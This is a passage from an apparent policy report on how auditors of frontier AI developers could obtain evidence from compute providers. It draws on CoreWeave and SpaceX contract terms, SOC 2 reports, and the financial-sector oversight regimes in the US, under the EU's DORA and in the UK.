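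The contract also restricts the evidence CoreWeave can create and keep. CoreWeave may collect statistics about its own performance, including how much of its capacity is in use, which would help with compute accounting. But the statistics must not be detailed enough to reveal OpenAI's data or confidential information. Whether a cluster was training a new model in a given week could well be confidential, so CoreWeave might breach the contract by classifying OpenAI's workloads. CoreWeave must also apply a "zero retention" policy to the data OpenAI stores or creates on its machines. This protects privacy, but it also means an auditor couldn't get a copy from CoreWeave of something OpenAI had deleted.

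An auditor may not be able to learn even the number of chips, because the order forms, which specify what OpenAI is buying, count as confidential. OpenAI can share confidential information with its consultants, but only if they need it for purposes connected with the contract. An auditor who plans to publish a report for outsiders may not qualify.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, from December 2023, is more favorable to auditors in some ways. It lets auditors receive confidential information if they need it under the contract. It also has a flow-down clause, which requires CoreWeave to make each subcontractor accept all the applicable obligations in the contract. But the published text gives Meta no general right to audit CoreWeave, so the flow-down clause doesn't extend such a right to subcontractors.

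Meta may cut off CoreWeave's access to Meta's data if CoreWeave fails to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about its privacy and security practices. CoreWeave also has broader freedom to monitor how Meta uses the service than it later got with OpenAI. But after a security incident, CoreWeave needs Meta's approval to make statements to third parties, including auditors, unless the law requires those statements.

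### What the redactions hide

OpenAI and Meta may still have audit rights, because CoreWeave removed passages that it considered immaterial and treats as private. In the OpenAI contract, these include the limits on liability, the deadline for reporting a security incident, the names of approved subcontractors and several longer passages. The security standards and data-protection terms appear only as titles in a list of exhibits, and either would be a natural place for an audit clause. If an exhibit to the OpenAI contract conflicts with the main text, the exhibit prevails.

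A developer can also have several contracts with the same provider. A CoreWeave loan agreement refers to another master services agreement with OpenAI, dated March 7, 2025. An auditor who had read only the May contract couldn't assume that its terms applied to all the chips OpenAI rents from CoreWeave.

CoreWeave filed another redacted services agreement on March 3, 2025. Law Insider's *0001193125-25-044231 Sample Contracts* (2025), a catalogue of documents in that filing, doesn't name the customer. It may be Microsoft, but that is only a guess. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI computing companies, traces Microsoft's spending at CoreWeave to an agreement signed in February 2023.

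The public knows less about SpaceX's contract with Anthropic. US companies don't have to file contracts made in the ordinary course of business unless their business depends substantially on them. In May 2026 SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing this one, according to capefearadvisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (2026). SpaceX's prospectus disclosed the rent, the end date and the notice period, but an auditor would need the whole contract to find out who can inspect Colossus.

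An auditor should therefore ask for unredacted copies of every compute contract, including exhibits and order forms, at the start of an audit. The developer may need the provider's consent to share them, and a refusal would be worth reporting.

### Minimum terms for an AI audit

The table contains plain-language drafts of the terms that a developer's contract with a compute provider would need to include. The figures are suggestions, not industry standards.

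| Subject | Minimum term |
|---|---|
| Scope | The auditor may examine records of which chips the developer could use, for how long and how heavily; who could enter the rooms or administer the machines; and which model versions the provider loaded, if it serves the model. The auditor may not read other customers' data. |
| Notice | The auditor gives 30 days' notice of a routine audit and two working days' notice after a serious incident. |
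| Log retention | The provider keeps these records for 24 months, even if the contract ends sooner. It stops deleting relevant records as soon as the auditor asks. |
| Site access | The auditor may visit any site that stores or runs the developer's models once a year, and again after a serious incident. The provider may supply an escort. |
| Confidentiality | The auditor protects the provider's secrets but may publish its conclusions, the kinds of evidence it saw and any refusal. |
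| Cost | The developer pays the provider's reasonable costs at rates set in the contract. |
| Subcontractors | The provider names every company that owns the building or the chips, or has physical access to them, and obtains the same promises from each. |
| Refusal | The provider gives written reasons within ten days. If they don't satisfy the auditor, it reports the refusal and the developer may withhold part of the fee. After 90 days the developer may end the contract without penalty. |

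These terms would work best in a three-party agreement. If the developer alone holds the rights, it may not use them when it expects an embarrassing answer. The auditor should at least have its own right to report a refusal.

How long records must be kept depends on when the audit finishes. An auditor checking all of 2028 might not finish until the middle of 2029, and could then need an entry log from January 2028, about 18 months earlier. Records also have to be kept after the contract ends, because either side can end the SpaceX lease on 90 days' notice. The OpenAI contract might not require this, because its list of clauses that survive termination includes confidentiality and data deletion but not the duty to preserve evidence after an incident. OpenAI could argue that this duty survives by its nature.

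Thirty days' notice gives the provider time to find an escort and separate other customers' records, but also time to fix or hide problems before the auditor arrives. This is a bigger concern when checking how guards behave at the door than when checking machine logs that the provider can't easily rewrite. Thirty days' notice also wouldn't satisfy AAL-4, which requires short-notice inspections.

The refusal clause is probably the hardest to negotiate. Both of CoreWeave's contracts forbid the customer from withholding money it owes, so the audit terms would need an exception. The sums could be large enough to matter, since withholding 1% of even the original rent of $1.25 billion a month would cost SpaceX $12.5 million a month, while the largest fine under the Illinois law is $3 million. SpaceX has also reportedly agreed to a partial fee reduction before, in its deal to rent about 110,000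 GPUs to Google. According to capefearadvisors, Google could take fewer chips at a reduced fee, or leave, if SpaceX delivered them late.

The subcontractor clause matters because cloud companies rent from one another. In *Microsoft Is a CoreWeave Rival. It's Also a Big Customer*, Weinberg and Gardizy reported that Microsoft planned to spend about $10 billion with CoreWeave. If Microsoft ran a developer's model on those machines, an audit right against Microsoft alone wouldn't give the auditor access to CoreWeave.

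### Would a provider agree?

OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave suggests that a large customer can get unusual terms. In 2023 CoreWeave kept the right to suspend Meta's service at its sole discretion, for reasons such as protecting its network. By 2025 it had agreed to suspend OpenAI's service only in a few listed situations, and had given up the right to end the contract if OpenAI used the service unlawfully. CoreWeave had good reason to be flexible, since Lockwood says that Microsoft alone supplied 62% of its revenue in 2024.

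A developer that could negotiate those terms could probably have negotiated an audit clause too, but it may not have wanted one. Asking for an audit right uses bargaining power that could otherwise get the developer cheaper or earlier chips, and the right helps an outsider check the developer's promises. The main weakness of relying on contracts is that the auditor's access depends on a negotiation in which neither side may want an audit. A developer with a legal duty to secure its infrastructure, as in the EU, has a stronger reason to ask for an audit right.

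Anthropic may find it harder to press its suppliers, because money already promised gives a customer little leverage. Anthropic says it has committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud, and Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) reports a commitment of $200 billion over five years to Google. CoreWeave's contracts work similarly. The company told investors that most of its revenue comes from multi-year "take-or-pay" agreements, under which customers pay for capacity whether or not they use it.

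SpaceX has a different kind of power, because it could respond to an unwelcome inspection by ending Anthropic's lease and using the chips itself. It trains its own models on the clusters it leases to Anthropic, and its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), gives the example of Grok 5 at Colossus II. Elon Musk wrote in May that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back". But SpaceX would lose an extremely valuable customer, so it might prefer to let an auditor in.

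Developers and compute providers can agree to add an audit clause before their existing contract ends. Anthropic is committed to Google and Amazon for years, but it could still negotiate an amendment with either company. Developers also keep renting more chips. OpenAI and CoreWeave announced three deals in 2025, worth up to $11.9 billion in March, $4 billion in May and $6.5 billion in September, according to CoreWeave (2025). OpenAI could have made an audit clause a condition of any of these deals, and asked for it to cover the chips it already rented.

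In both CoreWeave contracts, an order form overrides the main agreement where they conflict, so the parties could add audit terms in a new order without renegotiating the rest. OpenAI may also be able to use its right to request new features, which CoreWeave must provide unless they are impracticable, at cost plus a margin and on terms both companies accept. A secure feed of usage records for an auditor might count as a feature, but a tour of the building probably wouldn't.

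A common set of terms would also help. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all asked for the same clause, CoreWeave could prepare one procedure for all of them, and no developer would have to use its own bargaining power to be the first to ask for it. Smaller developers that couldn't negotiate the clause alone might then get it as a standard term.

### When the developer and the provider are one company

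Google has no outside supplier for the computers it owns, so the auditor's right of access has to come from its own contract with Google. That contract should name the data centres and cover the parent company and all its subsidiaries, so that a cloud division can't later say that only the research division agreed. This is simpler than dealing with a separate supplier, because one signature can bind the whole group. But if Google refuses access or leaves something out, no outside company is obliged to contradict it.

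In xAI's case, SpaceX has to sign the contract that gives the auditor access, because it runs the data centres. An audit clause in a contract between xAI and SpaceX would add little, because xAI is unlikely to enforce it against its owner.

These companies also rent computing power from others. Google has a deal for SpaceX's GPUs and Meta has a contract with CoreWeave, so an auditor with full access to everything Google or Meta owns could still miss part of their computing. Their contracts with outside suppliers need the same terms as Anthropic's.

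Access is also harder to arrange when AI companies share a data centre. Colossus runs Claude as well as xAI's computing, and SpaceX may have promised Anthropic to keep outsiders away from the machines Claude runs on. If SpaceX showed xAI's auditor only xAI's racks, the auditor would have to trust SpaceX about which racks those were. Anthropic's lease could solve this by letting any tenant's auditor count the chips in the building and see which company each one is assigned to, without access to what runs on them.

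## Can the auditor rely on someone else's report?

A developer's auditor who can't inspect a cloud company may still be able to read the reports that the company's outside auditors write for customers. These reports cover the company's controls, the procedures and technical safeguards meant to prevent errors and break-ins. Financial auditors have relied on similar reports for decades, and their rules set out when a report is good enough evidence.

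### How financial auditors handle outsourced systems

Suppose a manufacturer pays another company to run its payroll. The wages appear in the manufacturer's accounts, but the payroll company's software calculated them, so the manufacturer's auditor needs to know whether that company's controls work.

In the US, the rules for this are in the PCAOB's *AS 2601*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of listed companies. The Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 402* (2018) is the British version of the international standard. Under both, the customer's auditor works roughly as follows:

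1. Find out which of the supplier's services affect the customer's accounts.
2. Test whatever the customer's own records can establish. The manufacturer might recalculate a sample of payslips, for example, and the auditor can test those recalculations.
3. If that isn't enough, get a report from the supplier's auditor, visit the supplier or have another auditor visit.
4. Decide whether the report covers the right controls and the right period, and whether its author is competent and independent of the supplier.
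5. If there still isn't enough evidence, qualify the opinion, which means approving the accounts with a stated exception, or disclaim it, which means giving no opinion.

These standards apply to financial statements, so they don't bind an auditor of frontier AI. But the fifth step suggests what to do if Anthropic is willing to grant access and SpaceX refuses. If only the supplier holds certain records and the auditor can't get them, the Financial Reporting Council treats this as a limit on the scope of the audit, so the auditor doesn't have to accuse the customer of anything. The auditor then qualifies the opinion or gives none, depending on how much of the accounts the missing evidence could affect.

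The customer's auditor stays responsible for the conclusion, even if the supplier's auditor did much of the work. An auditor who approves a company's accounts normally can't cite the supplier's auditor as part of the basis for their opinion. The British standard makes an exception when the law requires the reference, provided the auditor states that the reference doesn't reduce their own responsibility. An auditor of frontier AI could include the same statement in Illinois, where the law requires a description of the kind of information reviewed.

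An auditor who accepts that responsibility must understand the supplier's systems. The Center for Audit Quality (2017), an American body for the audit profession, noted that auditors of securities brokers can struggle to understand how an outside supplier produces its information. A cluster of 100,000 chips is probably at least as hard to understand.

### SOC 1 and SOC 2

The most common reports on suppliers in the US are SOC (System and Organization Controls) reports. A SOC 1 report covers controls that could affect customers' financial statements, such as those at a payroll company. A SOC 2 report covers security and, if the supplier chooses, availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. An auditor of frontier AI would mostly want SOC 2, because theft of model weights is a security problem.

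Both kinds come in two types.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the supplier's auditor checks | Whether the controls exist and their design is suitable | The same, and whether the controls worked |
| Time covered | One date | A period, often six to twelve months |
| Tests of whether controls worked | None | Listed with their results |

A Type 1 report on a data centre could show that the site had locked doors and an entry log on June 30. The auditor would need a Type 2 report to find out whether the guards checked badges between January and June.

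A supplier often has subcontractors, and the report may leave them out. The PCAOB's *AI 18* ("AI" here means auditing interpretation) describes two ways to handle them. Under the carve-out method, the report excludes the subcontractor's controls and the supplier's auditor doesn't examine them. Under the inclusive method, the report covers both companies. The supplier chooses the method. The inclusive method is harder to arrange, because the subcontractor generally isn't the auditor's client and may not provide the evidence.

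Under either method, the supplier has to describe what the subcontractor does but ordinarily doesn't have to name it. A developer's auditor might therefore learn that another company runs the building, but not which one.

A report can also assume that the customer runs certain controls itself. Amazon might design its security assuming that Anthropic closes the accounts of employees who leave. If Anthropic forgot, a former employee could reach the weights even if every control at Amazon worked. Under the British standard, an auditor who relies on a Type 2 report must find out which of these customer controls matter and test them at the customer.

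### Following one claim about model weights

Suppose Anthropic claims that only 50 named employees could access the weights of an unreleased model during 2028. It keeps the weights on a cluster rented from a cloud company, in a building owned by a third party.

The auditor starts at Anthropic. They compare the list of 50 names with the accounts that can open the weights, check a sample of approvals, and ask an employee who isn't on the list to try to get in. If these checks find no problems, the claim is true of people who use Anthropic's accounts. But an administrator at the cloud company, or a technician who can open the servers, may be able to reach the weights without an Anthropic account.

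Anthropic gives the auditor the cloud company's SOC 2 Type 2 report. The auditor has to check whether the report covers everyone who might access the model weights.

| Who might reach the weights | Where the evidence should be | How the report could miss them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's employees | Anthropic's access list, approvals and logs | It assumes that Anthropic manages its own accounts |
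| The cloud company's administrators | Tests in the cloud company's report | It covers other services or sites, but not this cluster |
| Technicians from the hardware maker | The cloud company's report or the maker's | The cloud company carves out the maker |
| The building owner's guards and staff | The owner's own report, if it has one | The cloud company carves out the owner |

Even if the report covers the cloud company's administrators, its tests may not cover what the developer's auditor needs to know. A common control requires a manager to approve each administrator's access. That control could work perfectly while 200 administrators had approved access to machines that held the weights. The supplier's auditor gives an opinion only on the stated objectives, so the developer's auditor would still have to ask how many people had access and whether they could copy anything.

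The tests may also be too small for this purpose. Suppose the cloud company's auditor checked a random sample of 25 approvals and found nothing wrong. If 5% of all approvals broke the rules, the sample would have about a 28% chance of missing them all (0.95^25). If 1% did, the chance would be about 78%. A payroll auditor can tolerate a few wrong payslips because they hardly change the total, but one wrongly approved administrator could copy a whole model. Under the PCAOB interpretation, the report needs to state the sample size only when the tests turn up a relevant exception, so a clean report may not include the number needed for this calculation.

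The report may also cover a different period from the audit. If it covered October 2027 to September 2028, it would contain no tests for the last three months of 2028, so it would miss a new cluster if Anthropic moved the weights there in November. The next report would cover those months, but it wouldn't be ready until late 2029. Suppliers often fill such a gap with an unaudited letter from management stating that nothing important has changed. The Financial Reporting Council suggests stronger remedies, such as extending the tests over the remaining months or testing how the customer monitors the supplier.

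The auditor might be able to report that only the 50 employees had Anthropic accounts with access, and that tests of the cloud company's administrators found no problems up to September. If the report excluded the building's owner and the auditor found no other evidence about the owner's staff, the auditor should say so. The original claim, that only the 50 employees could reach the weights, would remain unverified.

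### What the AI and cloud standards add

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security standards, has written guidelines for auditing companies that develop AI models, which it calls "model providers". *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers some of what a general SOC 2 report might miss. Under the guidelines, auditors should obtain any SOC 2 Type 2 reports or similar certificates the developer has and confirm that they cover its training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure.

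That scope check is useful because a developer could have an excellent report that covers its office computers and customer website but not the cluster where it trains models. But if SpaceX owns the cluster, a report on Anthropic could cover Anthropic's software there and still carve out SpaceX.

Under the guidelines, auditors should also get a complete inventory of the models a developer built or changed during the period, and compare it with training logs, code repositories and deployment records. This comparison could reveal a model that somebody forgot to list, but not one trained on a cluster whose logs the developer withheld.

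Auditors should verify that the developer signs the weights, tracks their versions and validates them before deployment. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered the weights since the developer signed them, but it can't rule out copying, because an exact copy has the same signature.

The companion Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) applies to companies such as Amazon. Under these guidelines, auditors should confirm that the cloud company has metrics on how it allocates resources, and check whether they can see the automatic responses to unusual customer use. These metrics could be a good starting point for compute accounting. But a cloud company can show that it monitors allocation without telling the auditor how many chips Anthropic used.

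FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services for federal agencies, puts more emphasis on who does the assessing. Cloud companies have generally had to hire assessors that FedRAMP recognises, and agencies can reuse one assessment instead of each repeating it. Recognition should keep out some incompetent assessors, but the cloud company still pays whoever it hires. An assessment also covers only a defined set of systems, so an auditor would learn little from it about a commercial cluster outside that set, even one run by the same company.

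Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a newer plan by the AICPA (the American accountants' professional body) and a company called AIUC to pair SOC 2 reports with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. These tests would help keep the evidence current, but they wouldn't help with questions about physical access.

A SOC report on Google Cloud might not help with an audit of Google either. Cloud reports are written for customers and their auditors, and Google may train its own models on clusters that no customer uses. The auditor would have to check whether the report covers those clusters before using it as evidence about Gemini.

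### Who chooses the supplier's auditor?

The company being examined has a lot of influence over a SOC report. It hires and pays the auditor, decides which services to include and chooses between Type 1 and Type 2. It can usually set the control objectives too, although the auditor has to be satisfied that they are reasonable. These choices often let a company keep a weakness out of the report without lying or making the findings false.

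The supplier's auditor must be independent of the supplier, but PCAOB rules don't require independence from each customer. The firm that examines Amazon could therefore also do business with Anthropic. An auditor of Anthropic who relied on that firm's report should ask about any business ties, particularly since Amazon owns shares in Anthropic.

Customers may also be slow to learn about problems at a supplier. If the supplier's auditor discovers fraud that could affect customers, the auditor first asks the supplier's management whether it has told them. If management hasn't and won't, the auditor goes to the board's audit committee. If the committee doesn't respond properly, the auditor considers resigning. The standard doesn't tell the auditor to warn customers directly, so if Amazon's auditor resigned, Anthropic might know only that Amazon had changed auditors.

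Desai points to two further problems. An evaluator may have helped design the controls it is testing, and customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for approval of the whole system. Both problems are real, although Desai has a commercial interest in stricter rules about who can do this work because she runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance.

### The accusations against Delve

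Delve, a San Francisco start-up, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other certifications. In 2026 an anonymous writer on Substack accused it of generating identical audit reports, fabricating evidence of its customers' security controls and sending certification work to unaccredited firms overseas.

Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputed the claims and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Several customers, including the AI start-ups Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to its rivals. In a statement on April 4, Delve said cybersecurity and forensic investigations had kept it from commenting earlier. It has since parted ways with its backer, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, according to press coverage reposted by Infinity Compliance. These departures don't prove fraud, and the allegations remain unproven.

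Delve's explanation is plausible for the wording, since auditors do use standard language and the PCAOB publishes sample reports for them to adapt. Identical test results would be harder to explain. *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, suggests that readers should be curious when dozens or hundreds of companies all report zero incidents. It also says that fabricated reports are probably not the norm, but that nobody can tell how widespread they are.

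The case is a reason to check how the supplier's auditor reached a conclusion before relying on it. Under the PCAOB standard, the customer's auditor should ask about the supplier's auditor's professional reputation. Suggested further steps are meeting that auditor, reviewing the test plan and reading more of the underlying documents. Somebody who fabricated a report might find it hard to produce the original screenshots, logs and interview notes for 25 tests.

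A sham report is probably less likely at Amazon, where many large customers and their auditors read the report, than at a small company whose customers only want to see that one exists. But a developer that rents from several suppliers relies on every supplier's auditor, including the least careful.

### Asking the supplier's auditor for more

Most of these gaps exist because the report was written for thousands of customers, but a developer can ask for extra work. Under the PCAOB standard, the supplier's auditor can check actual figures as well as controls, using steps that the customer, the supplier and both their auditors agree on beforehand. Amazon might accept this more readily than a visit from an unfamiliar auditor, because its own auditor already knows the buildings and has promised confidentiality.

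An auditor of frontier AI could ask for checks like these:

| Missing evidence | What the supplier's auditor could do |
|---|---|
| Chip allocation | On random dates, compare the serial numbers of chips assigned to the developer with the developer's own list |
| Chip use | Recalculate one month's chip-hours from the original meter data |
| Custody of the weights | List everyone who could reach the machines that hold the weights, including subcontractors, and test whether they could copy them |
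| Old hardware | Trace a sample of failed drives from removal to destruction |
| Deployed model | Compare a fingerprint of the weights loaded on the machines with that of the audited model |

The first two checks would produce numbers for compute accounting. The third would cover what people could do with their access, not just whether managers approved it. An accounting firm might need engineers' help with some of this work, and the developer would presumably have to pay for it.

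A letter from the supplier would be much cheaper, but the Financial Reporting Council explains that it can be reliable evidence only if it confirms figures the customer has recorded independently. Otherwise, the letter just repeats the supplier's own records. A confirmation from SpaceX that Anthropic used 50,000 chips would therefore be useful if Anthropic had counted them itself, but nearly worthless if Anthropic had copied the number from SpaceX's bill.

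Developers could also try to change the standard report. The PCAOB allows outside parties, including regulators and groups of customers, to set the control objectives that a supplier's auditor tests. OpenAI and Meta could ask CoreWeave to adopt an objective such as "no administrator can copy a customer's model weights without the customer's approval", which CoreWeave's auditor could test every year. CoreWeave could refuse, and neither OpenAI's nor Meta's auditor could overrule it.

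## How did financial supervisors reach banks' cloud companies?

Bank supervisors have more power over cloud companies than an auditor of Anthropic has. A supervisor is a public authority that examines banks and can order them to fix what it finds, and a bank can't operate without a licence. When banks moved their records and software onto rented computers, part of what supervisors examined moved into data centres owned by companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Supervisors in the US, the EU and the UK slowly extended their oversight to those companies.

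### The Federal Reserve visits Amazon

The Bank Service Company Act lets American regulators examine companies that perform services for banks. It also helps regulators find these companies by requiring banks to notify their regulator in writing when they hire a technology company for certain services, as WBK Firm's *FDIC Issues Guidance Identifying Gaps in Technology Service Provider Contracts* explains. Regulators had long monitored banks' technology suppliers, but Perkins Coie's *The Federal Reserve Is Considering Oversight of Data Storage TSPs* describes their interest in cloud storage as new in 2019.

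In April of that year, examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond visited Amazon in Virginia. They focused on "resiliency and backup systems", according to The Daily Beast's *Federal Reserve Examined Amazon Facility in Virginia*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Amazon let them read certain documents on its own laptops while an employee watched. Risk.net's *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers* calls this the first formal examination of a cloud provider. It also says the regulators visited Amazon's offices, so they may not have seen a data centre.

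At around the same time, a former Amazon employee broke into data that the bank Capital One kept in Amazon's cloud. The same examiners regulated Capital One and apparently didn't know about the break-in, according to American Banker's *Fed's examination of the cloud; lawmakers seek meeting with CapOne, Amazon*. This is understandable, because an examiner checking whether backups work has no particular reason to look for an intruder in one customer's account. But examiners with legal authority can visit a cloud company and still miss a theft if they aren't looking for one, which matters to an auditor worried about stolen model weights.

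Officials described their powers differently. A deputy general counsel at the Federal Reserve said the Fed believed the Act covered technology companies as well as banks. The chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many banks, said her agency had only "limited ability" to examine outside suppliers, Banking Dive reported. Both statements can be true, since an agency may have legal authority but too few staff to use it. In November 2019, seven months after the Amazon visit, the Federal Reserve was still considering whether to examine companies that store banks' data. It later began hiring more staff for on-site examinations of cloud companies.

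Two members of Congress, Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez, proposed going further in a 2019 letter to the Treasury secretary, reported by CFO Dive. They asked him to have regulators consider designating the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google as "systemically important", a status meant for payment and clearing systems. Regulators would then have overseen the cloud companies because the financial system depended on them, rather than because a particular bank had hired them. The EU and the UK later adopted a similar idea.

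Supervisors' power to examine suppliers doesn't get banks better contracts. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Cloud Report* (2023) lists six challenges in banks' use of the cloud. The first is that banks get too little information to assess cloud services before buying them and to monitor them afterwards. Another is that banks, especially smaller ones, may struggle to negotiate good terms because they have so few cloud companies to choose from, according to the press release, U.S. Treasury's *New Treasury Report Assesses Opportunities, Challenges Facing Financial Sector Cloud-Based Technology Adoption* (2023).

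A small bank that can't get an answer from Amazon can tell its regulator, which may have the power to ask Amazon directly. Anthropic's auditor has no such authority to turn to in the US, although Anthropic itself has more leverage than a small bank because Amazon would notice if it left.

### Europe puts the audit right in the bank's contract

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) directly regulates contracts between financial firms, including banks, insurers and brokers, and their technology suppliers. It dates from December 2022 and has applied since January 17, 2025. Article 1, in a copy published by Osborne Clarke, separates the rules for these contracts from the rules for direct oversight of the most important suppliers.

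The contract rules, most of them in Article 30, bind the financial firm, which must then get its supplier to agree to the terms. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* lists the subjects a contract must cover. The table compares some of them with what an AI auditor needs.

| Subject of the term | What it does for a bank | What a similar term could do for an AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Audit and inspection | The bank can check the supplier's controls | Give access to entry logs and usage records, if the scope includes them |
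| Cooperation with regulators | The supplier answers the bank's supervisor | Let officials question the compute provider |
| Incidents | The bank learns about a failure or break-in | Preserve and reveal logs from outside the developer's systems |
| Subcontracting | The bank knows who else is involved | Reveal who owns the building or the chips |
| Return and deletion of data | The bank can change supplier | Show that no copy of the weights stayed behind |
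| Attack tests that imitate real criminals, for critical services only | The bank finds weaknesses before criminals do | Test whether an intruder could reach the weights |

Amazon can refuse a single small bank's request for an inspection right and lose very little. But DORA requires every financial firm in the EU to have that right, so Amazon has to offer it in some form or give up the whole sector. The bank doesn't have to use any bargaining power, because it can truthfully say that it isn't allowed to sign without the clause. This is DORA's main attraction as a model for AI audits. OpenAI and Anthropic may not want to give up cheaper chips in exchange for an audit clause, and a similar law would take that choice away from them.

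The right may be of little use in practice. Cloud companies mostly met the similar duty in the EU's data-protection law by offering reports from their own auditors, and they have good reason to prefer doing the same here. A bank that accepts such a report has technically used its right without inspecting the cloud company's premises itself.

DORA may also reach AI developers through the banks that use their models. On July 31, 2026, the EU's financial supervisors issued a statement on the risks that frontier AI models create for financial firms. It put no new duties on the companies that supply the models, but banks will probably ask these companies harder questions about their security and subcontractors, according to Mondaq's commentary.

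Suppose a bank uses Claude to decide which payments to block as fraudulent and classes this as a critical function. Anthropic is then the bank's supplier, and Amazon may be Anthropic's subcontractor. The bank would need audit and inspection rights in its contract with Anthropic, and DORA's extra rules on subcontractors could push Anthropic to get similar rights from Amazon. An auditor might then see the machines that answer the bank's requests, but would not see the clusters on which Anthropic trains the next Claude, since the bank isn't buying anything that runs there.

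### Several banks, one inspection

In a pooled audit, several banks use their inspection rights together by sharing one inspection of a cloud company. They agree on a list of questions, appoint one team and share its findings, and each bank then works out what the findings mean for its own systems. If every bank inspected separately, cloud companies would spend much of the year hosting inspections.

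Suppose 20 banks each want to spend five days inspecting the same cloud company. Separate visits would take 100 days. If a joint team can answer all their questions in ten days, each bank pays for half a day instead of five, and the cloud company has to explain controls such as door locks only once.

The banks, as customers, hire the auditor and set the scope, unlike with a service-organisation report. If they want to know how many administrators can open a customer's storage, they can add that question to the audit, and the supplier can't quietly leave it out.

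AI developers could likewise send a joint team to shared sites such as Colossus to inspect the guards, the cameras, the disposal of old drives and the powers of SpaceX's administrators. The findings would matter to every tenant.

Pooled audits would work badly for compute accounting. Banks in a pool lose little by sharing their findings, because the findings cover things they have in common, such as the data center's doors. But Anthropic's rivals would like to know how many chips it rents and how busy they are, so the audit team would have to report the shared findings to everyone and each tenant's chip count only to that tenant's auditor. Pooling would also save less with three tenants than with 20 banks.

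### Nineteen suppliers under direct oversight

The second part of DORA lets officials deal with a supplier without going through a bank. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate the suppliers they consider critical to the financial sector.

A supplier must meet every criterion to be designated critical under DORA. Reed Smith's *DORA designation and oversight of critical third party service providers* explains that the authorities consider how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important its financial customers are, and how heavily those customers rely on it. The authorities also consider how easily customers could replace the supplier, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

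To apply the criteria, the authorities needed to know which companies supplied which financial firms. They got this from registers in which each firm records its technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, an average of 0.18 each, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*, which implies about 19,000 firms. With registers from so many firms, a supplier that one bank forgot to record would probably still appear in another firm's register.

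On November 18, 2025, the authorities published a list of 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. The list also includes companies that run data centres or networks or make financial software, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). The data-centre companies matter here because a cloud company's own audit report may leave out the owner of the building, but a supervisor that has designated the owner can examine that owner directly.

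Each designated supplier has a lead overseer, one of the three authorities, with an examination team that draws staff from these authorities and from national supervisors. For all 19 the lead overseer is the European Banking Authority. EIOPA, the insurance authority, describes the work after designation as a cycle:

1. The team assesses the risks at the supplier.
2. It plans the year's oversight.
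3. It carries out examinations.
4. The lead overseer issues recommendations and follows up on them.

The authorities can also take advice from a pool of outside experts, whose names they publish. A supplier that isn't on the list of critical suppliers can apply to join it for a fee of €50,000. Some might want to join, perhaps to reassure customers.

Suppliers pay for the oversight, and the authorities prepared to collect the first fees in 2026. A supplier can choose or dismiss the auditor who writes its service-organisation report, but it can't do the same with its examiners. If compute providers or developers paid for AI audits this way, auditors would have less reason to worry about losing a client.

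It is too early to know whether the oversight works. By the end of 2025, the authorities had set up examination teams and drafted plans for 2026, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). By July 2026, they had taken no enforcement action against any designated supplier. PwC Legal's *Financial Services* predicts that the real test will come when recommendations force financial firms to rewrite their contracts. On that view, the authorities will still depend partly on a supplier's customers to put recommendations into effect, even though they oversee the supplier directly.

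Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, note that European regulators could still have limited control over American cloud providers, even though the list includes some European subsidiaries.

### Britain starts with four cloud companies

The UK created a similar regime in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. It came into force in January 2025, but nothing visible happened under it for a year and a half. Near the first anniversary, MLex's *UK 'critical third parties' regime to mark one year* reported that the government still hadn't designated any critical third parties, despite warnings from lawmakers. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee said the government must designate the major AI and cloud providers.

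In British law, a critical third party is a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK's financial system or confidence in it. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, decides which companies to designate, usually on regulators' recommendation, though it can act without one. Every designation is public because the Treasury makes it through regulations (HM Treasury, 2024).

The first four designations took effect on July 13, 2026. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names the companies as Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) dates five more designations to November 17. These covered BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge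 and Form3, which supply services such as investment software and payments.

The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly oversee the nine companies. The regulators can gather information, assess the companies' resilience, and make and enforce special rules for them. The companies must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed, especially in a major incident.

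This oversight covers only the services that matter to the financial system. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* calls the scope "deliberately narrow". If Amazon runs a British bank's payments in one building and hosts Claude's training in another, the regulators have no authority over the second building.

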